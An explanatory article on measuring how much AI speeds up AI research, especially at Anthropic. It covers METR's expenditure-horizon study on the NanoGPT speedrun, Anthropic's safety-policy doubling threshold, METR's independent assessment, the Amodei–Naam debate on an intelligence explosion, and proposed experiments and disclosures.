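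A comparison with output before AI is more informative. Anthropic also says that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they used to. METR reports that its researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers. That exceeds the limit of 1.5 in the example where coding takes a third of the time. The limit assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, so it no longer applies if researchers can use extra code in place of other work, for instance by automating their analysis. If research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double research output.

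But more code doesn't always lead to more finished software. According to an O'Reilly article, the share of software builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8 per cent, a five-year low, and less of the new code reaches production. This shows how an eightfold rise in merged code could produce a much smaller rise in useful results, although the finding is not about AI laboratories.

Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads while people supervise only the general direction. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in those ratings could affect the index.

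Even with perfect ratings, the index would not show how much less research people would have completed without AI. In each row of the table below, people alone would have completed 100 units of research.

| What happens | Units led by people | Units led by AI | AI's share | Gain in useful research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over some work, and people spend the time saved on checking it | 74 | 26 | 26% | None |
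| AI adds projects worth a tenth as much as the others | 100 | 35 | 26% | 3.5% |
| AI adds projects worth as much as the others | 100 | 35 | 26% | 35% |
| AI adds such projects and also doubles what people can do | 200 | 70 | 26% | 170% |

As the last row shows, the index counts none of AI's contribution to a project led by a person, even if AI halves the time the project takes. The index can also rise quickly without a similar rise in contribution. After a small improvement in an agent's reliability, a manager might check its work once a week instead of once an hour, which could move a whole project into the "led by AI" category.

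### Agents and people with the same budget

Comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money avoids this problem. METR (2026) proposed such a measure in July, the *expenditure horizon*. With a small budget, agents usually achieve more than people, but their returns diminish faster. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people achieve as much as agents.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that people need about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, assuming roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. It based the hours on interviews with two contributors who had set 25 of the contest's 82 records, and on a language model's estimate of how long each record had taken. METR then ran six AI models for up to five days each, with a budget of up to $10,000 and 32 chips for experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about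 86 seconds.

The apparent gains from the two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested them. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that was unlikely to help with other models, but he praised GPT-5.5's new way of loading data.

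The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR values all the human work on the contest over two years at about $250,000, so even the highest of these figures is small. It concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to progress on NanoGPT. But experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. The study also left out people working with agents, which is how most AI-assisted research happens. A researcher who took an agent's cheap early gains and then continued by hand would do better than either could alone.

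Agents have more trouble when the goal isn't a single number. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from unpublished research projects. The agents handled the engineering in both runs, but the original researchers rejected the results. One agent considered and discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never changed its solution again, although it had 110 hours left. Both runs used less than half of the budget for model use. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest why agents can do much of the work on a project and still contribute little to its main idea.

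### Has AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which automated research doubles the pace of progress. To know whether it has reached that threshold, Anthropic has to establish that progress is twice as fast, that the faster pace has lasted, and that AI caused the speedup.

The second takes time. If the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, doubling that pace adds only 2.5 extra points in two months, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single model's score. After six months, the extra is 7.5 points, which is much harder to explain as error.

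Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

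Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 either. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That lower bound doesn't rule out a doubling, so the negative finding means only that Anthropic had not established one.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its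 own development?*).

On published scores alone, the jump to Mythos Preview looks like a single step. When three unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October are included, the faster pace seems to have continued. The size of the acceleration is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

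METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If we take 80 per cent as AI's share of the acceleration, we can estimate how fast progress would have been without the new help from AI.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without the new help from AI | Factor due to AI |
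|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 |

On METR's central figures, the pace has nearly doubled, but AI has multiplied it by only about 1.6. The factor reaches 2 only near the top of the interval. Help that AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise the central estimate a little, to about 1.7 if that help had made the earlier pace 10 per cent faster. These figures are rough because they combine an average over the whole year with METR's guess about the end of it. But they show that the answer depends on whether the threshold refers to the whole acceleration or only to AI's part. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not claiming to speak for the study, thinks from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

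The study can also be used to check what employees report. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Redwood's formula, a true twelvefold uplift would make progress almost three times as fast. The measured pace would require an uplift of only about 4.7 if AI caused all of the acceleration, and about 3.2 if AI accounted for a factor of 1.6. Either the employees overestimate their gains, or the formula overestimates how much those gains speed up progress.

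Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

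### Amodei and Naam

In September 2026, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. The strongest support for his view came two months later, when METR, an outside group with access to internal data, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled and ruled out the most obvious alternative cause. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Some well-informed people had predicted a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, for example, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

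The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in the same month as Amodei's essay, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists his main arguments. Naam says that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and he expects each further gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before. He also argues that faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money, and that published results show no sign of acceleration.

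OpenAI's own data support his first argument well, even though the company has every reason to stress its success. OpenAI said in September that its systems could do research tasks that would take its staff days. But Theo Jaffee, whom Noahpinion cites, points out that in OpenAI's data, AI has not yet fully automated even smaller research tasks. As long as people have to do part of each task, they limit the speed of the feedback loop.

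METR's report weakens the last argument, because companies' best models are no longer the published ones. Noahpinion objects that the report relies on Anthropic's own index and on private data, so readers have to guess how much of it to believe. The lower estimate of 1.4 is also consistent with Anthropic partly catching up with its competitors. Still, METR's reading of the internal data is better evidence about Anthropic's pace than the lack of a bend in the trend of public scores.

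Naam's conclusion doesn't depend on that argument alone. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach a gain of 1, its gain is now 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually raise growth by 11 to 25 per cent. METR's guess of a factor of 1.6 from AI, a 60 per cent increase, is well above that. The two figures measure slightly different things, because some of AI's help comes from growing training compute, which is outside the loop. But if METR's guess is even roughly right, Naam's estimate of the loop is probably too low.

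A stronger feedback loop may still not sustain itself. Amodei and Naam could both be right, Amodei that AI has sped up progress and Naam that each further speed-up will be smaller. METR's comparison covers one year and one change of slope, so it can't show whether returns are diminishing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, found that progress had accelerated but that each step had cost more than the last.

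### What would settle it

A trial inside a laboratory could measure how much a better model speeds up research. For three months, half of the research teams would use the newest model and the other half one from several months earlier, with equal staff and experimental compute. If the models were 5 ECI points apart, the first group would be 1.5 times as productive as the second at the 9 per cent gain per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated from past uplift, and twice as productive at the 15 per cent needed for a self-sustaining loop.

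Giving half the teams in each group double the compute would turn this into a crossed experiment, like the ones with old and new solvers. If the extra compute helped the teams with the newer model much more than the others, then a shortage of compute would be holding back AI's contribution. The trial would be hard to run well because teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other for three months, and a company in a race would have to give up progress in half of them.

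Smaller studies could improve on the existing ones. METR suggests shorter and better-paid trials, or giving every participant the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold tasks where AI helps most. It also recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, and wants to repeat its survey inside AI companies. For the expenditure horizon, the most useful addition would be a group of people working with agents.

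Companies could also release data without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024 and for research spending divided among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public data exist on spending to run these systems, so outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory makes faster progress because its AI systems are better or because it runs many more of them. Cunningham and colleagues also ask what share of technical advances AI produced, which would be closer to a measure of AI's contribution than the share of all work AI does.

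Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed making some of these disclosures compulsory. According to InfoCom, they want companies to report how much research AI has automated, how fast progress is, how they divide their research spending and when they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors inside the companies. These auditors could examine the evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. If two teams saw the same private data and separately estimated AI's share of the acceleration, the gap between their estimates would show how much of METR's 80 per cent depends on judgement.
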